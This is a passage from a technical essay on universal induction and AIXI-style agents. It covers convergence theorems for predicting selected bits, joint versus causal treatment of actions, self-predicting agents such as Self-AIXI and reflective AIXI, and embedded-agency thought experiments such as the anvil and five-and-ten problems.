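A rule might instead abstain by running forever. Such a rule could correctly identify every program that halts and never return an answer about the rest. No procedure can then locate a program's first mistake, because checking an earlier bit may take forever. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem is false for such rules.

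The theorem guarantees nothing about the odd bits. Two predictors built on different reference machines might keep disagreeing about the odd bits even if they come to agree about every even bit.

### Why plain M can fail

Most convergence theorems hold for both M and M_norm, but this one, surprisingly, holds only for M_norm. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which each even bit repeats the bit before it, yet the probability M gives the correct even bit falls infinitely often below a fixed number less than one.

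The construction uses strings whose one-bit extensions have very little probability under M. For a given n, it starts with the empty string and computes increasingly accurate lower bounds on M. Whenever the lower bound for one of the two extensions exceeds 2^(−n), it appends the other bit. Each step excludes strings with a total weight of more than 2^(−n), and the total weight available is at most one, so there are fewer than 2^n steps. Both one-bit extensions of the final string z therefore have weight at most 2^(−n).

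But z itself weighs much more than that. A program can carry out this procedure, printing each bit as it appends it, and needs to specify only n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits. If n is 40, then ignoring constants, M(z) is at least 1/1600, while z's two extensions together weigh at most 2^(−39). M therefore gives a probability of at most about one in 340 million that any further bit arrives.

Lattimore and colleagues string such z's together, making each one extreme enough to outweigh the effect of those before it, and then write every bit twice. In the resulting sequence, M's missing probability exceeds a fixed level at infinitely many even positions. If we read this missing probability as the chance of death, M has learned the copying rule but repeatedly assigns a substantial chance to the sequence ending before the copy arrives.

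This matters less if the user only wants to guess the bit. Rescaling does not change the ratio between M's probabilities for the two bits, so from some point on M gives the right bit the higher probability, just as M_norm does. Lattimore and colleagues add that M's probability for the right bit never falls below some positive constant.

The failure also depends on the definition of M. Lattimore and colleagues define M through a universal machine, which always has some programs that stop producing output. Bauwens and Kuznetsov work with a wider class: any semimeasure that a program can approximate from below and that dominates all others of its kind. In a footnote, they say they expect plain predictions to fail for some members of this class but not for all.

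For the copying rule, one can build a member that does not fail. Let y be a string that has obeyed the rule so far and ends with an odd bit b. Define

$$M'(yb) = \tfrac12\big[M(y)+M(yb)\big], \qquad M'(y\bar b)=\tfrac12 M(y\bar b)$$

and let M′(y) be the sum of the two. Strings that have broken the rule keep half their old weight. M′ gives every string at least half of what M gives it, so it is still universal, and by construction it loses nothing between an odd bit and the even bit after it. The wrong bit's probability under M′ is at most M(yb̄)/M(y), which goes to zero by the theorem about M_norm. This repair works for one rule at a time, since M′ can still lose probability at the positions that some other rule selects.

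### Rates from a two-player game

The 2011 theorem proves only a limit, so it doesn't show how many mistakes to expect. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the total error on the selected bits is at most a constant times K(f), the complexity of the rule, as it is for a computable sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov answered the question in October 2026 with a proof that does not depend on the unpublished note. They write M for the predictor that this report calls M_norm.

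They translate the problem into a game on the tree of all binary strings. Alice places weights on strings. She may raise a weight but never lower it, and the total may not exceed one. Bob sends one unit of flow down from the root. At each string he can pass on no more flow than has arrived, and he can hold some back for later. He may add flow but never withdraw it. Alice tries to find a branch along which the ratios of weight to flow are large, and Bob tries to keep them small on every branch.

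Alice's weight at a string represents the M-weight of the programs that first break the rule right after that string. Bob's flow represents a hypothesis that always obeys the rule. Suppose Bob has a computable winning strategy and plays it against weights that come from increasingly accurate approximations of M. A program can then approximate his final flow from below, so the flow is one of M's hypotheses, and M dominates it. M_norm's error at each selected bit is therefore at most a constant times Alice's weight divided by Bob's flow.

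In the basic version of his strategy, Bob waits for, say, ten strings, each a prefix of the next, whose weights all exceed a tenth of their flow. He then pushes just enough extra flow through all ten that one of the weights no longer exceeds a tenth of its flow. If he pushes δ, the excess of weight over a tenth of the flow falls by δ/10 at each string, so the total excess falls by δ. Alice's weights add up to at most one, so Bob pushes at most one unit of flow in total and never runs out. In the end, fewer than ten strings on any branch have a weight above a tenth of their flow.

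Bob can play this strategy for the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on at the same time if he tolerates a few more strings at each. With fewer than i(i+1)2^i strings above the threshold 2^(−i), the squares of the ratios along a branch add up to at most

$$\sum_{i\ge1} i(i+1)\,2^i\left(\frac{2}{2^{i}}\right)^2 = 4\sum_{i\ge1}\frac{i(i+1)}{2^i} = 32$$

This leaves out at most three strings whose weight exceeds their flow, and a small change to the strategy handles them. Without the squares, the left side would be the sum of 2i(i+1), which is infinite.

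The squared errors of M_norm on the selected bits therefore have a finite sum, so the errors go to zero. The same argument, with Alice playing m(x), the weight of the halting programs, proves the missing lemma. The squares of m/M have a finite sum along every sequence, so m/M goes to zero.

The bound is poor. For a rule with a k-bit program, the sum of squared errors is at most a constant times k⁴4^k. Almost all of this comes from dominance, since M guarantees Bob's hypothesis a share of only about 2^(−k), and squaring doubles the exponent. Ignoring the constant, the bound for a 20-bit rule is about 1.8 × 10¹⁷, whereas Solomonoff's theorem gives 13.9 for a 20-bit source. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether this exponential growth is real or only a weakness of the proof.

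The plain sum of errors can diverge. In that version of the game, Alice has an advantage because she can wait to see Bob's moves before placing all her weights. If she had to place them all at the start, Bob could divide his flow in proportion to the weights further down and keep the sum of the ratios on every branch at or below one. Andreev and Kumok, who invented the game, give a small example in which she exceeds one. Alice puts a weight of 1/4 on each of the strings 0 and 00. If Bob sends less than half his flow to 0, both ratios are above 1/2, so their sum exceeds one. If he sends more than half, less than half is left for the string 1, so she puts her remaining weight of 1/2 there and gets a ratio above one. If he sends exactly half and passes all of it on to 00, she puts the 1/2 on 01 instead. Bob can send at most another half to 01, so the ratio there is at least one, and the ratio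 at 0 adds at least 1/4.

By repeating such tricks on ever deeper trees, Andreev and Kumok show that the ratios m(x)/M(x) add up to infinity along some sequence. This carries over to predictions because a program that prints x and halts needs only a few more bits to print x and then the wrong bit. Hence

$$M_{norm}(\bar b\mid x) \;\ge\; c'\,\frac{m(x)}{M(x)}$$

for some other constant c′. Bauwens and Kuznetsov make the growth explicit. For infinitely many lengths N, there are strings of N bits that obey the rule and on which M_norm's total error is at least of the order of log N/(log log N)². The copying rule is one of the rules for which this happens. From above, the total grows no faster than about (log N)², times a factor that is exponential in the length of the rule.

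The odd bits that cause this can be of a familiar kind. Andreev and Kumok prove that their sequence can be one in which a program eventually confirms every 1 but can never confirm a 0, as in a record of which programs halt.

### Better bounds for classifiers

Rules for online classification are easier to learn than selected-bit rules in general. For a classifier whose program has k bits and runs within a computable time limit fixed in advance, Bauwens and Kuznetsov bound the sum of squared errors on the labels by a constant times k³(log k)⁴. For 20 bits, again ignoring the constant, this is under three million, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁷ for selected-bit rules in general.

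The improvement is possible because all classifiers predict bits at the same positions, the labels. Take the roughly one million classifiers with 20-bit programs. At each label, some predict 0 and the rest predict 1, so Bob can follow the majority. Whenever the minority prediction is correct, at least half of the remaining classifiers are ruled out, and this can happen at most 20 times. Bob therefore needs only about 20 strategies, instead of one for each of the million rules. This is the idea behind the halving algorithm, a standard method in online learning. It fails for rules in general, because one rule may make no prediction where another predicts a bit, and then there is no majority to follow.

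Even for classifiers, the plain sum of errors can grow without limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show this for the classifier that labels everything 0. For suitably chosen inputs, M_norm's total error over N labels again grows at least as fast as log N/(log log N)².

The inputs cause this trouble only because M_norm also predicts them. A predictor can instead take each input as given and assign probabilities only to the labels. Its plain errors on the labels then add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, for any sequence of inputs and without normalisation. For a 20-bit classifier, k ln 2 is again 13.9. The proof is the same as for an agent's percepts given its actions, with the inputs in place of the actions.

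### Noisy rules and rules that give a range

Cutting programs at their first mistake does not work if the rule involves chance. Suppose each even bit copies the odd bit before it with probability 0.8. A program that prints 10 has not contradicted this rule, so there is no mistake at which to cut it. Lattimore and colleagues listed the noisy case as an open problem.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) solves this problem for a different predictor. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself, and randomises where any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. Kusum's hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle. When a program stops producing output, the oracle fills in the missing probability, so every hypothesis is a proper measure. One hypothesis dominates all the others, and programs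 with access to the oracle can compute its predictions to any accuracy.

A program can now consult the predictor on the odd bits and copy on the even ones, so this ideal rival belongs to the class and the predictor dominates it. If the rule and the fixed overhead together take 100 bits, the predictor's total loss on the selected bits is at most 100 ln 2, or 69.3 nats. Each time the predictor gives the right bit a probability below 0.9, it loses at least 0.105 nats, so this happens at most 657 times on any sequence that obeys the rule. A predictor's error is never larger than its loss, so the plain errors also add up to at most 69.3. For this predictor, then, the answer to Lattimore and colleagues' question about rates is yes.

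Kusum's main theorem covers rules that only give a range. After each history, the rule states a lower and an upper limit for the probability that the next bit is a 1, and it can abstain by giving the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the rule gives a range from 0.7 to 0.9 at some step, and the predictor says 0.95. The rival changes this to 0.9, the nearest permitted value, and otherwise predicts as before. Whatever the true probability within the range is, this change lowers the expected loss, by an amount at least twice the square of the correction, here 0.005 nats. But by dominance the rival's total advantage can never exceed 69.3 nats. The expected number of steps on which the predictor is more than 0.1 outside the range is therefore at most

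$$\frac{100 \ln 2}{2\times 0.1^2} \approx 3{,}466$$

This holds for every process that respects the limits, whether or not it is computable. A noisy rule with exact probabilities, such as copying with probability 0.8, is the special case in which the two limits are equal, and the predictions then converge to the true probabilities. When the limits differ, the theorem does not guarantee this convergence, and the predictor may keep assigning 0.88 even if the true probability is always 0.75.

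The result extends to rules about the next several bits taken together, such as the probability that at least one of the next ten is a 1. For m bits, the upper limit on the sum of squared errors is slightly more than m times as large. Vanessa Kosoy constructed a forecaster in 2017 that learns a broader family of such incomplete models. Kusum newly shows that a Solomonoff-style predictor learns the rules with ranges without any special construction, and at a known rate.

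Kusum also proves a guarantee that covers the arbitrary bits. It applies, for example, to all the steps at which the predictor gave a 1 a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, with steps near the edges of the range given less weight. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted proportion of 1s among these steps ends up between 0.3 and 0.4, on every sequence. If the predictions had a lasting bias, a hypothesis that shifted them slightly in the right direction would gain on the predictor without limit, which dominance rules out. A predictor can meet this condition without knowing anything about the odd bits by giving each of them probability one half, provided that half of them are 1s.

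Kusum points out that none of this settles the noisy case for M_norm. The proof needs a rival that can consult the predictor, but M's hypotheses have no access to a reflective oracle. The question was still open in late 2026.

### A 1 after nothing but zeros

Now suppose that every odd bit so far has been 0. The sequence is then all zeros, which fits both the copying rule and the rule that every bit is 0. If the next odd bit is 1, what will M_norm predict for the even bit that follows?

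The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues does not answer this, because it concerns the limit along a sequence, and the error at any single step does not affect the limit. The bounds on total error do not answer it either, because Kusum's bound of 69.3 nats would allow the predictor to give the second 1 a probability as low as e^(−69) on one occasion.

M_norm's error at this step does not shrink as the run of zeros gets longer. The error is at least a constant times m(x)/M(x), and Andreev and Kumok note that this ratio stays above a positive constant when x consists of n zeros and a 1. Any program that prints such a string has to specify n, as a halting program does, so the two types of program have comparable weights. So after any number of pairs of zeros followed by a 1, M_norm gives both 0 and 1 at least some fixed positive probability.

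The size of these probabilities depends on the reference machine. Consider a hypothesis that picks an even n with probability proportional to 2^(−K(n)), then prints n zeros, a 1, and zeros forever. By Leike and Hutter's lemma, a weighted average of this hypothesis and M is still universal. If the hypothesis has a large enough weight, the resulting M_norm gives a probability above 99% to a 0 after the first 1, for every n. If 1s keep arriving at odd positions and the copying rule holds, this predictor eventually becomes nearly certain that each 1 will be copied. If no 1 ever arrives, it becomes nearly certain of every even bit it sees, but it would still give a 99% probability to a 0 after a 1.

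## Actions as inputs or as events to predict: formal comparisons

If the odd bits in the last example are an agent's actions and the even bits are its percepts, the agent has always chosen 0, and the 99% is the predictor's estimate of what would happen if the agent chose 1. The predictor makes this estimate by treating the 1 as one more observed symbol and predicting the symbol after it. AIXI uses a different method, because its hypotheses do not predict actions.

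### Two ways to ask "what if I did b?"

AIXI gets a program's prediction for an action b by supplying b as the input, which does not change the program's weight. The earlier bound on total error holds for every sequence of actions, even if the actions are incomputable or an adversary who knows the mixture picks them one by one.

The hypotheses of a joint predictor are programs that print the whole history, actions included. Let ρ be a mixture of such hypotheses λ with prior weights $w_\lambda$. The probability of a percept e after the history h and the action b is then a ratio:

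$$\rho(e \mid hb) = \frac{\rho(hbe)}{\rho(hb)} = \sum_\lambda \frac{w_\lambda\,\lambda(hb)}{\rho(hb)}\;\lambda(e \mid hb)$$

The fraction inside the sum is the weight of λ once b counts as data. Since λ(hb) is λ(h) times λ(b | h), and the same holds for ρ, the weight equals

$$w_\lambda(hb) = w_\lambda(h)\,\frac{\lambda(b \mid h)}{\rho(b \mid h)}$$

When a joint predictor conditions on an action b, a hypothesis gains weight if it gave b a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave b a lower one. This happens even if b has not been taken. AIXI's rule takes actions as inputs, so conditioning on b does not change the weights.

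### A hypothesis that expected the action

Suppose an agent at the machine with two buttons has always pressed left, which pays 0.5 per step. According to the normal hypothesis, the right button pays 0.9 per step, and the agent presses it with a probability of one in a billion at each step. The strange hypothesis, which is 20 bits longer, describes a world in which the agent presses left until now, then presses right at this step and jams the machine permanently. Both fit the history almost perfectly, so the normal hypothesis has about a million times the weight of the strange one.

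Conditioning on a right press multiplies the normal hypothesis's weight by 10⁻⁹ relative to the strange one's. The odds now favor the strange hypothesis by 10⁹/2²⁰, or about 950 to 1. The joint predictor therefore assigns a 99.9% probability to a right press jamming the machine, and values the press at about 0.0009 per step. If AIXI gives the two machines the same million-to-one odds, it values a right press at 0.9 per step. AIXI therefore presses right and the agent using the joint predictor presses left, even though the two predictors agree on everything that has happened.

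An event with a probability of one in a billion carries about 30 bits of surprise, and the strange hypothesis needs only 20 extra bits to avoid it. If the agent were known to press right one time in a thousand, the surprise would be 10 bits, and the normal hypothesis would still be favored by about 1,000 to 1. Exploration thus helps a joint predictor even before the agent explores again, because its predictions about b come from ordinary hypotheses once b is no longer so improbable.

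When the agent presses left, it refutes the strange hypothesis, which gave that press probability zero. But a similar program specifies the next step instead, and another specifies the step after that. AIXI can keep one untested false hypothesis forever, whereas here observations keep eliminating false hypotheses and new ones take their place.

The example is unfair to the joint predictor because it omits a program that a Solomonoff mixture also contains, in which the agent presses right at this step and the machine pays as usual. This program doesn't have to describe a jam, so it should be shorter than the strange one. If it is 18 bits longer than the normal hypothesis, then after conditioning it has four times the weight of the strange one, and the predictor gives an 80% probability that the machine pays. Pressing right is then worth 0.72, so the agent presses right.

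The joint predictor goes wrong when a single short clause explains both the unusual action and a bad result. "The agent's hardware has failed" might be such a clause, if the fault makes the agent press odd buttons and also stops its rewards. If the clause takes 12 bits, it outweighs the 18-bit program by 64 to 1. A working agent with good reasons for pressing the right-hand button would then treat doing so as a sign that it had broken down.

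The two methods agree if the prior weight of each hypothesis is the weight of a policy times the weight of an environment. Every environment is then paired with the same collection of policies, so conditioning on b multiplies the weight of every environment by the same factor. That factor cancels, leaving AIXI's answer. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, prove this for a general class of agents. They call a prior coupled if it does not factor in this way, and prove that the Solomonoff prior is coupled on every reference machine, because a world in which the agent's policy resembles some part of its environment takes fewer bits to describe than the policy and the environment take separately.

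### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use the name "joint AIXI" for an agent that replaces AIXI's mixture over environments with M, the Solomonoff prior over whole histories. The agent gets its percept predictions from M by conditioning on each action, and then plans as AIXI does. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, they observe that researchers had usually assumed this agent would fail, without proving it.

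Wyeth and Hutter link the agent to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory, by contrast, considers only what the action would cause. The news comes from the factor λ(b | h) in the weights. They add that joint AIXI's planning is somewhat short-sighted, because its prediction of the next percept takes into account the preceding action but not the later actions the agent intends to take.

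In the test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward is the bit it chose. This is the copying rule from the theorems on selected bits, with actions in the odd positions and percepts in the even ones. So for some sequence of actions, M's probability for the correct reward is infinitely often below a fixed level less than one, and the product of the probabilities M gives to the rewards so far goes to zero. In AIXI's mixture, the same product never falls below a positive constant. If the environment takes 10 bits to specify, the product stays above 1/1,024, and the total loss stays below 7 nats. Joint AIXI's total loss on that sequence is infinite, so the joint predictor does not dominate AIXI's mixture.

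Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate the joint predictor either, because using actions as evidence should sometimes help prediction.

When the environment is deterministic, normalisation fixes the joint predictor's failure, and its probability for the correct percept goes to one whatever the actions are. A program for such an environment eventually prints each percept, so the percept is a computable function of the history before it, and the selected-bits theorem for M_norm applies. Percepts that take several bits need only a fixed binary code. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance.

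The negative result is limited because it relies on an adversarial action sequence, built by consulting M at every step and choosing actions that make its predictions fail. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI's own actions do not come from any of its hypotheses, so little else can be assumed about them. But joint AIXI may never produce such a sequence, and nobody has shown that it behaves badly in a reasonable environment. In the echoing environment, for instance, an agent that settled on always choosing 1 would generate an endless string of 1s. That string is computable, so Solomonoff's theorem would apply, and M would learn to predict the rewards.

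Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that does at least as well as both, up to a constant factor. It takes every joint hypothesis, keeps only its predictions for percepts given the past and the current action, and treats the result as an environment. It then averages these environments with weights that change only when percepts arrive. The new mixture dominates the predictor of joint AIXI because M is one of the joint hypotheses. It also dominates AIXI's mixture because another joint hypothesis combines that mixture with an agent that picks its actions by coin flips. The new mixture contains evidential predictions alongside causal ones but, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, evaluates them by the causal standard.

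This mixture learns the echo for every sequence of actions, but its guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes. It may also be harder to approximate than AIXI's mixture, because it averages conditional predictions, which in general no program can approximate from below.

### Agents that can predict themselves

Joint AIXI runs into difficulty because its policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which means that no hypothesis describes the history it and its environment generate. Ordinary AIXI has the same problem when its environment contains another AIXI. Three designs avoid this by including the agent's own policy among the hypotheses.

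Reflective AIXI, which Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, uses programs that can consult a reflective oracle. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will print 1 with probability above one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be false. The oracle therefore answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, which is consistent with the oracle's random answer.

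With such an oracle, an agent can be optimal for a mixture over all oracle programs and still be an oracle program itself. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that there is no longer reason to treat its actions as adversarial. They add that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can keep revising its guess at each of the oracle's answers and eventually settle on the right one. Ordinary AIXI has no comparable result unless one accepts approximately optimal actions.

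Reflective AIXI still takes actions as inputs, so it has the same problem as AIXI with actions it never takes. Its predictions for the actions it takes converge even if the environment contains other agents of its kind. For untaken actions, the oracle adds some arbitrariness. If an environment's program runs forever after a right press, the oracle fills in the missing probability, but its definition doesn't determine how. Observations correct any resulting errors along the path the agent takes, but if the agent never presses right, nothing corrects its predictions about what would follow.

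Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. The agent keeps two mixtures, one over environments, which learns from percepts, and one over policies it might be following, which learns from its own actions. At each step it chooses the action that would be best if it then behaved as its policy mixture predicts. It optimizes only the current action, but its effective planning horizon can grow over time as the policy mixture learns that the agent keeps making these one-step improvements and predicts more of them.

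Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain assumptions. One is that the agent's policy class contains its actual policy, and researchers have since used reflective oracles to build such a class. Another concerns the gap between the best possible value and the value the agent expects given its predicted behaviour. This gap must not be much larger after an arbitrary action than after the actions the agent normally takes.

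A small example shows why that condition matters. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 uses a machine with a left and a right button. Pressing left pays 0.5 per step. Pressing right pays nothing and leads to a second choice. If the agent presses right again, the machine pays 1 at that step and at every later step. If it presses left, it gets nothing and the machine returns to the start. The agent knows all of this, but its policy mixture gives a 99% probability to its pressing left at the second choice, which it has never reached.

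The first right press is then worth at most

$$0.9 \times (0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.45) \approx 0.41$$

so the agent keeps pressing left for 0.5. If it ever reached the second choice, it would press right, because that is worth 1 and pressing left is worth 0.45. Its belief about the machine is correct. What it has wrong is its own behaviour after an untaken action, and since it never gets there, it never finds out. The gap in value is 0.54 after a right press and 0.40 after a left press, a ratio of 1.36. With this discount factor, the condition allows a ratio of less than 1.11. Planning two steps ahead would solve this case, but for any fixed number of steps one can require a longer run of right presses, if the agent is patient enough for the reward to be worth it.

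Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds for all reasonable hypothesis classes, except perhaps some exotic ones. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this for the Solomonoff prior. For every fixed planning depth, there is a computable environment and a reference machine for which the agent never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even though its hypothesis class contains the truth. Their construction builds on the dogmatic prior.

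### One model of agent and world

The third design, the embedded agent of Meulemans and colleagues, replaces the two mixtures with a single mixture over universes, each describing the agent and its environment together. The agent updates its weights on its actions as well as its percepts, so its own actions can be evidence about what kind of world it is in. In the basic version, it plans using the predictions it gets by conditioning, much as joint AIXI does.

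The agent's own universe has to be in the class, and Meulemans and colleagues give two constructions that include it. One uses a reflective oracle and allows planning over an unlimited horizon. The other uses a new oracle that answers questions only about the agent's own mixture, such as whether the probability that the next bit is 1 exceeds 0.7. The new oracle does not have to fill in the output of programs that run forever, so it stays closer to Solomonoff's original predictor. But a program may consult it only a limited number of times per symbol, so the agent can plan only approximately and a finite number of steps ahead. If the agent's accuracy and planning depth increase over time, it still approaches the best response to its beliefs.

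In both constructions, the mixture's predictions of percepts and of the agent's own actions converge to the truth with probability one. As before, this result applies only to the history that occurs.

Conditioning on an action the agent does not take gives an answer only if the mixture assigns that action positive probability. A broad mixture always does, but the true distribution it converges to may assign the action probability zero. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both always cooperate, the true probability of defecting is zero, so conditioning on defection under the true distribution would require dividing by zero.

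Meulemans and colleagues define the missing answer as the limit of the predictions made after the action in question by a sequence of models that give every action some probability and approach the true model. Suppose the models give mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε. The other copy then defects whenever the agent does, so defecting yields a payoff of 1 and cooperating is better, however small ε is. If the models instead give probability ε to the agent alone defecting, they approach the same true model, but defecting yields a payoff of 3. The agents' observed behaviour is rational under the first limit and irrational under the second, and no amount of data distinguishes the two limits.

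The prior determines what an agent does while it is still learning. In another of their examples, two such agents play a repeated game, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with probability α that the other player follows exactly the same policy as itself, and probability 1 − α that the other's policy is an independent draw from a common prior. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains 1 if the other player is a copy and loses 1 if it is not. The agent therefore cooperates once it gives the copy hypothesis a probability above one half.

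Suppose both players have defected for k rounds, and let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a random policy defects that many times against a defector. The copy hypothesis needs one such policy and the independent hypothesis needs two, so the probability of a copy is now

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

If α is 0.1, the probability of a copy exceeds one half when $m_k$ falls below 1/9. If policies that always defect against a defector hold 5% of the prior, $m_k$ eventually drops below 1/9, and both agents cooperate from then on. If those policies hold 20%, $m_k$ never falls below 0.2, the probability of a copy never rises above 36%, and both agents defect forever. They never become convinced that they are copies, even though they are, because after enough rounds both hypotheses predict further mutual defection almost equally well.

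Meulemans and colleagues call the outcomes that such agents reach subjective embedded equilibria. These are the self-confirming equilibria of the earlier section, except that a player's beliefs may also link its own choice to the choices of others. In general environments, where the agent must also learn its rewards, they prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, some mixtures and limits make those policies an equilibrium, so the concept excludes almost nothing. The cause is again that an agent's observations don't constrain its beliefs about actions it never takes. The proof also covers ordinary agents that take actions as inputs. They conclude that embedded agents also need deliberate exploration, and leave adapting methods such as Thompson sampling to future work.

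Could an agent that takes actions as inputs behave in the same way as an embedded one? It could, given the right environments. If one hypothesis is that the other player's move copies the agent's own, and this hypothesis has a prior weight of α, the agent will begin to cooperate under the same kind of condition. Its reason is false, since it believes that its choice causes the other's. More generally, one can always take a joint predictor's conditional answers and declare them to be a single environment. AIXI with only that environment in its class would act exactly like the embedded agent. (It would differ under Thompson sampling, because it would have only one hypothesis to draw.)

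I conclude that whether actions are inputs or events to predict matters mainly because it affects the prior. Either kind of predictor can hold almost any belief about an untaken action. A joint Solomonoff prior gives considerable weight to worlds in which the action is evidence of something else, because such worlds can have short programs. In a mixture over environments, a theorist has to write each such link as a causal law, which usually looks contrived.

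### Percepts as selected bits

Wyeth and Hutter's failure theorem and the open question about chance both concern predictors without oracles. For a reflective predictor, Kusum's result on noisy rules answers the corresponding question about agents, although her paper does not discuss agents. To apply her result, we take the actions as the arbitrary bits, the percepts as the selected bits, and a computable environment μ, which may involve chance, as the rule.

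The rival for comparison now predicts each action as the reflective predictor ξ does and each percept as μ does, and ξ dominates it as before. The factors for the actions cancel, which leaves

$$\prod_{k} \xi(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k) \;\ge\; 2^{-(K(\mu)+C)} \prod_{k} \mu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

where the constant C does not depend on μ or on the actions.

This inequality fails for M in the echoing environment, but here it holds for every sequence of actions, including incomputable ones and ones that an adversary picks. If K(μ) + C is 20 bits, the expected total squared error is at most 13.9, the same figure as for AIXI. A joint predictor with a reflective oracle therefore learns about the actions the agent takes as reliably as a predictor that receives them as inputs, except that C may be large.

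The inequality also limits the damage from strange hypotheses, provided that the agent acts. Suppose the right button delivers a coin, but the strange hypothesis leads by 950 to 1 when the agent presses that button. The predictor then gives the coin a probability of about 1/950 and loses about 6.9 nats when it arrives. In a deterministic environment where the total loss is at most 13.9 nats, this can happen at most twice. After two such presses, no program that predicts a jam after a right press can have such a lead again, whatever step it predicts the jam for.

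The inequality does not constrain beliefs about a right press that never happens. Kusum uses this freedom in another theorem, which constructs a reflective predictor that also encodes every hypothesis in the class. The construction assigns a string of some number of 1s followed by a 0 to each pair of a hypothesis and a history. It then replaces ξ's prediction after that string with 1/3 + p/3, where p is the probability of a 1 under that hypothesis after that history. Anyone who can query the new predictor can recover every hypothesis from these values.

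Any infinite sequence begins with at most one of the code strings, so at most one prediction along it changes. The new predictor has a total loss at most ln 3 (about 1.1 nats) greater than ξ's and satisfies the same convergence theorems. Its predictions after the other code strings are unrelated to what would follow them, and no observation in the actual sequence will correct them.

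## Thought experiments about agents inside the world they predict

Wyeth and Hutter mention the usual comparison of AIXI to a video game player, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but does not think the game is simulating them. A robot's computer, however, is one of the objects in the room, and a falling anvil can break it. Critics of AIXI have built several thought experiments on this difference. Most ask what an agent would expect from an action it has never taken or is certain not to take.

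### The anvil

Suppose a robot runs AIXI on an impossibly powerful computer and earns its reward by doing science. It drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Critics argue that nothing in the theory would lead the robot to expect the danger. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print percepts, so the agent can predict which percepts will follow the impact, but it cannot consider that the impact might end them.

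AIXI's mixture does contain programs that stop printing, and Martin and colleagues interpret the probability lost to them as a chance of death. AIXI researchers have also replied that the mixture doesn't need such programs, since a program can just print a black screen and a reward of 0 forever after the impact. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value in an environment that may stop as in one that instead moves to a permanent state with a reward of 0.

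The critics answer that AIXI will still assign death a low probability, because every percept so far has been followed by another and a clause about stopping makes a program longer, and so less probable a priori. But a program may predict an end without such a clause. A commenter on the online essay *Solomonoff’s solipsism* describes a hypothesis that has simple physical laws for an eternal universe and still predicts that the data will soon end, because the camera that supplies them is about to fail.

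Surviving makes AIXI more confident of its safety than it should be. Suppose every step carries a 1% risk of death. Martin and colleagues compare this true environment with a safe one that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds in favour of the risky environment by 0.99, so after 459 steps they are below 1% of their initial level. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent cannot update after it dies. AIXI's estimate of the risk from the actions it takes therefore goes to zero, whatever the real risk is.

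AIXI cannot learn from surviving an action it never takes. In one example, it must choose between a safe action and jumping off a cliff. It expects the jump to kill it, so it never jumps and never becomes more confident that it would survive. The anvil case is similar to those of the cliff and the untried button, because AIXI has not observed the outcome. Its expectation depends on its prior and on the laws it has learned elsewhere, perhaps from watching anvils crush other computers. The critics are right that nothing guarantees AIXI will protect itself, but they have not proved that it will destroy itself. AIXI's defenders add that people also need evidence to know that an anvil is dangerous.

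An agent that expects to die won't necessarily be careful, because its behavior also depends on the range of rewards. Lost probability counts as a reward of 0, which is the worst possible outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Martin and colleagues point out that if the designer shifts all rewards to lie between −1 and 0, death becomes the best possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will seek it.

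AIXI's defenders have a good reply to the charge that it cannot foresee changes to its own machinery. Suppose that after step 718, damage makes the robot AIXI controls raise its right arm whenever AIXI chooses the left. An environment that swaps the arms after step 718 is computable, so AIXI can learn it like any other computable environment. An upgrade is harder for a computable approximation of AIXI to handle, because predicting what the upgraded agent would do may take more computation than the present agent has.

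A less familiar argument concerns the opposite failure. A program that simulates the whole room, including a computer that runs an approximation of AIXI, already produces the robot's movements. It doesn't need to read AIXI's actions from its input, so it may be shorter than a program that connects the input to the robot's arms. If AIXI comes to favour this program, it will expect the same reward from every action. No observation refutes the program, because it correctly predicts every movement the robot makes and is wrong only about what would have happened if AIXI had chosen differently.

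### Five and ten

AIXI does not assign probabilities to its own actions, so it is never certain what it will do, but an agent that models its own computer may be. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the problem this causes, using a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent cares only about money and knows everything about the situation, including its own program.

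The agent can't use conditional probability to evaluate an act that has probability zero, because that means dividing zero by zero. It could instead try to prove statements such as "if I take the five, I get five dollars". But in standard logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so for an agent that takes the ten, "if I take the five, I get a million dollars" is also true.

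Demski and Garrabrant's agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten, as one would expect. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof that the agent's search will reach.
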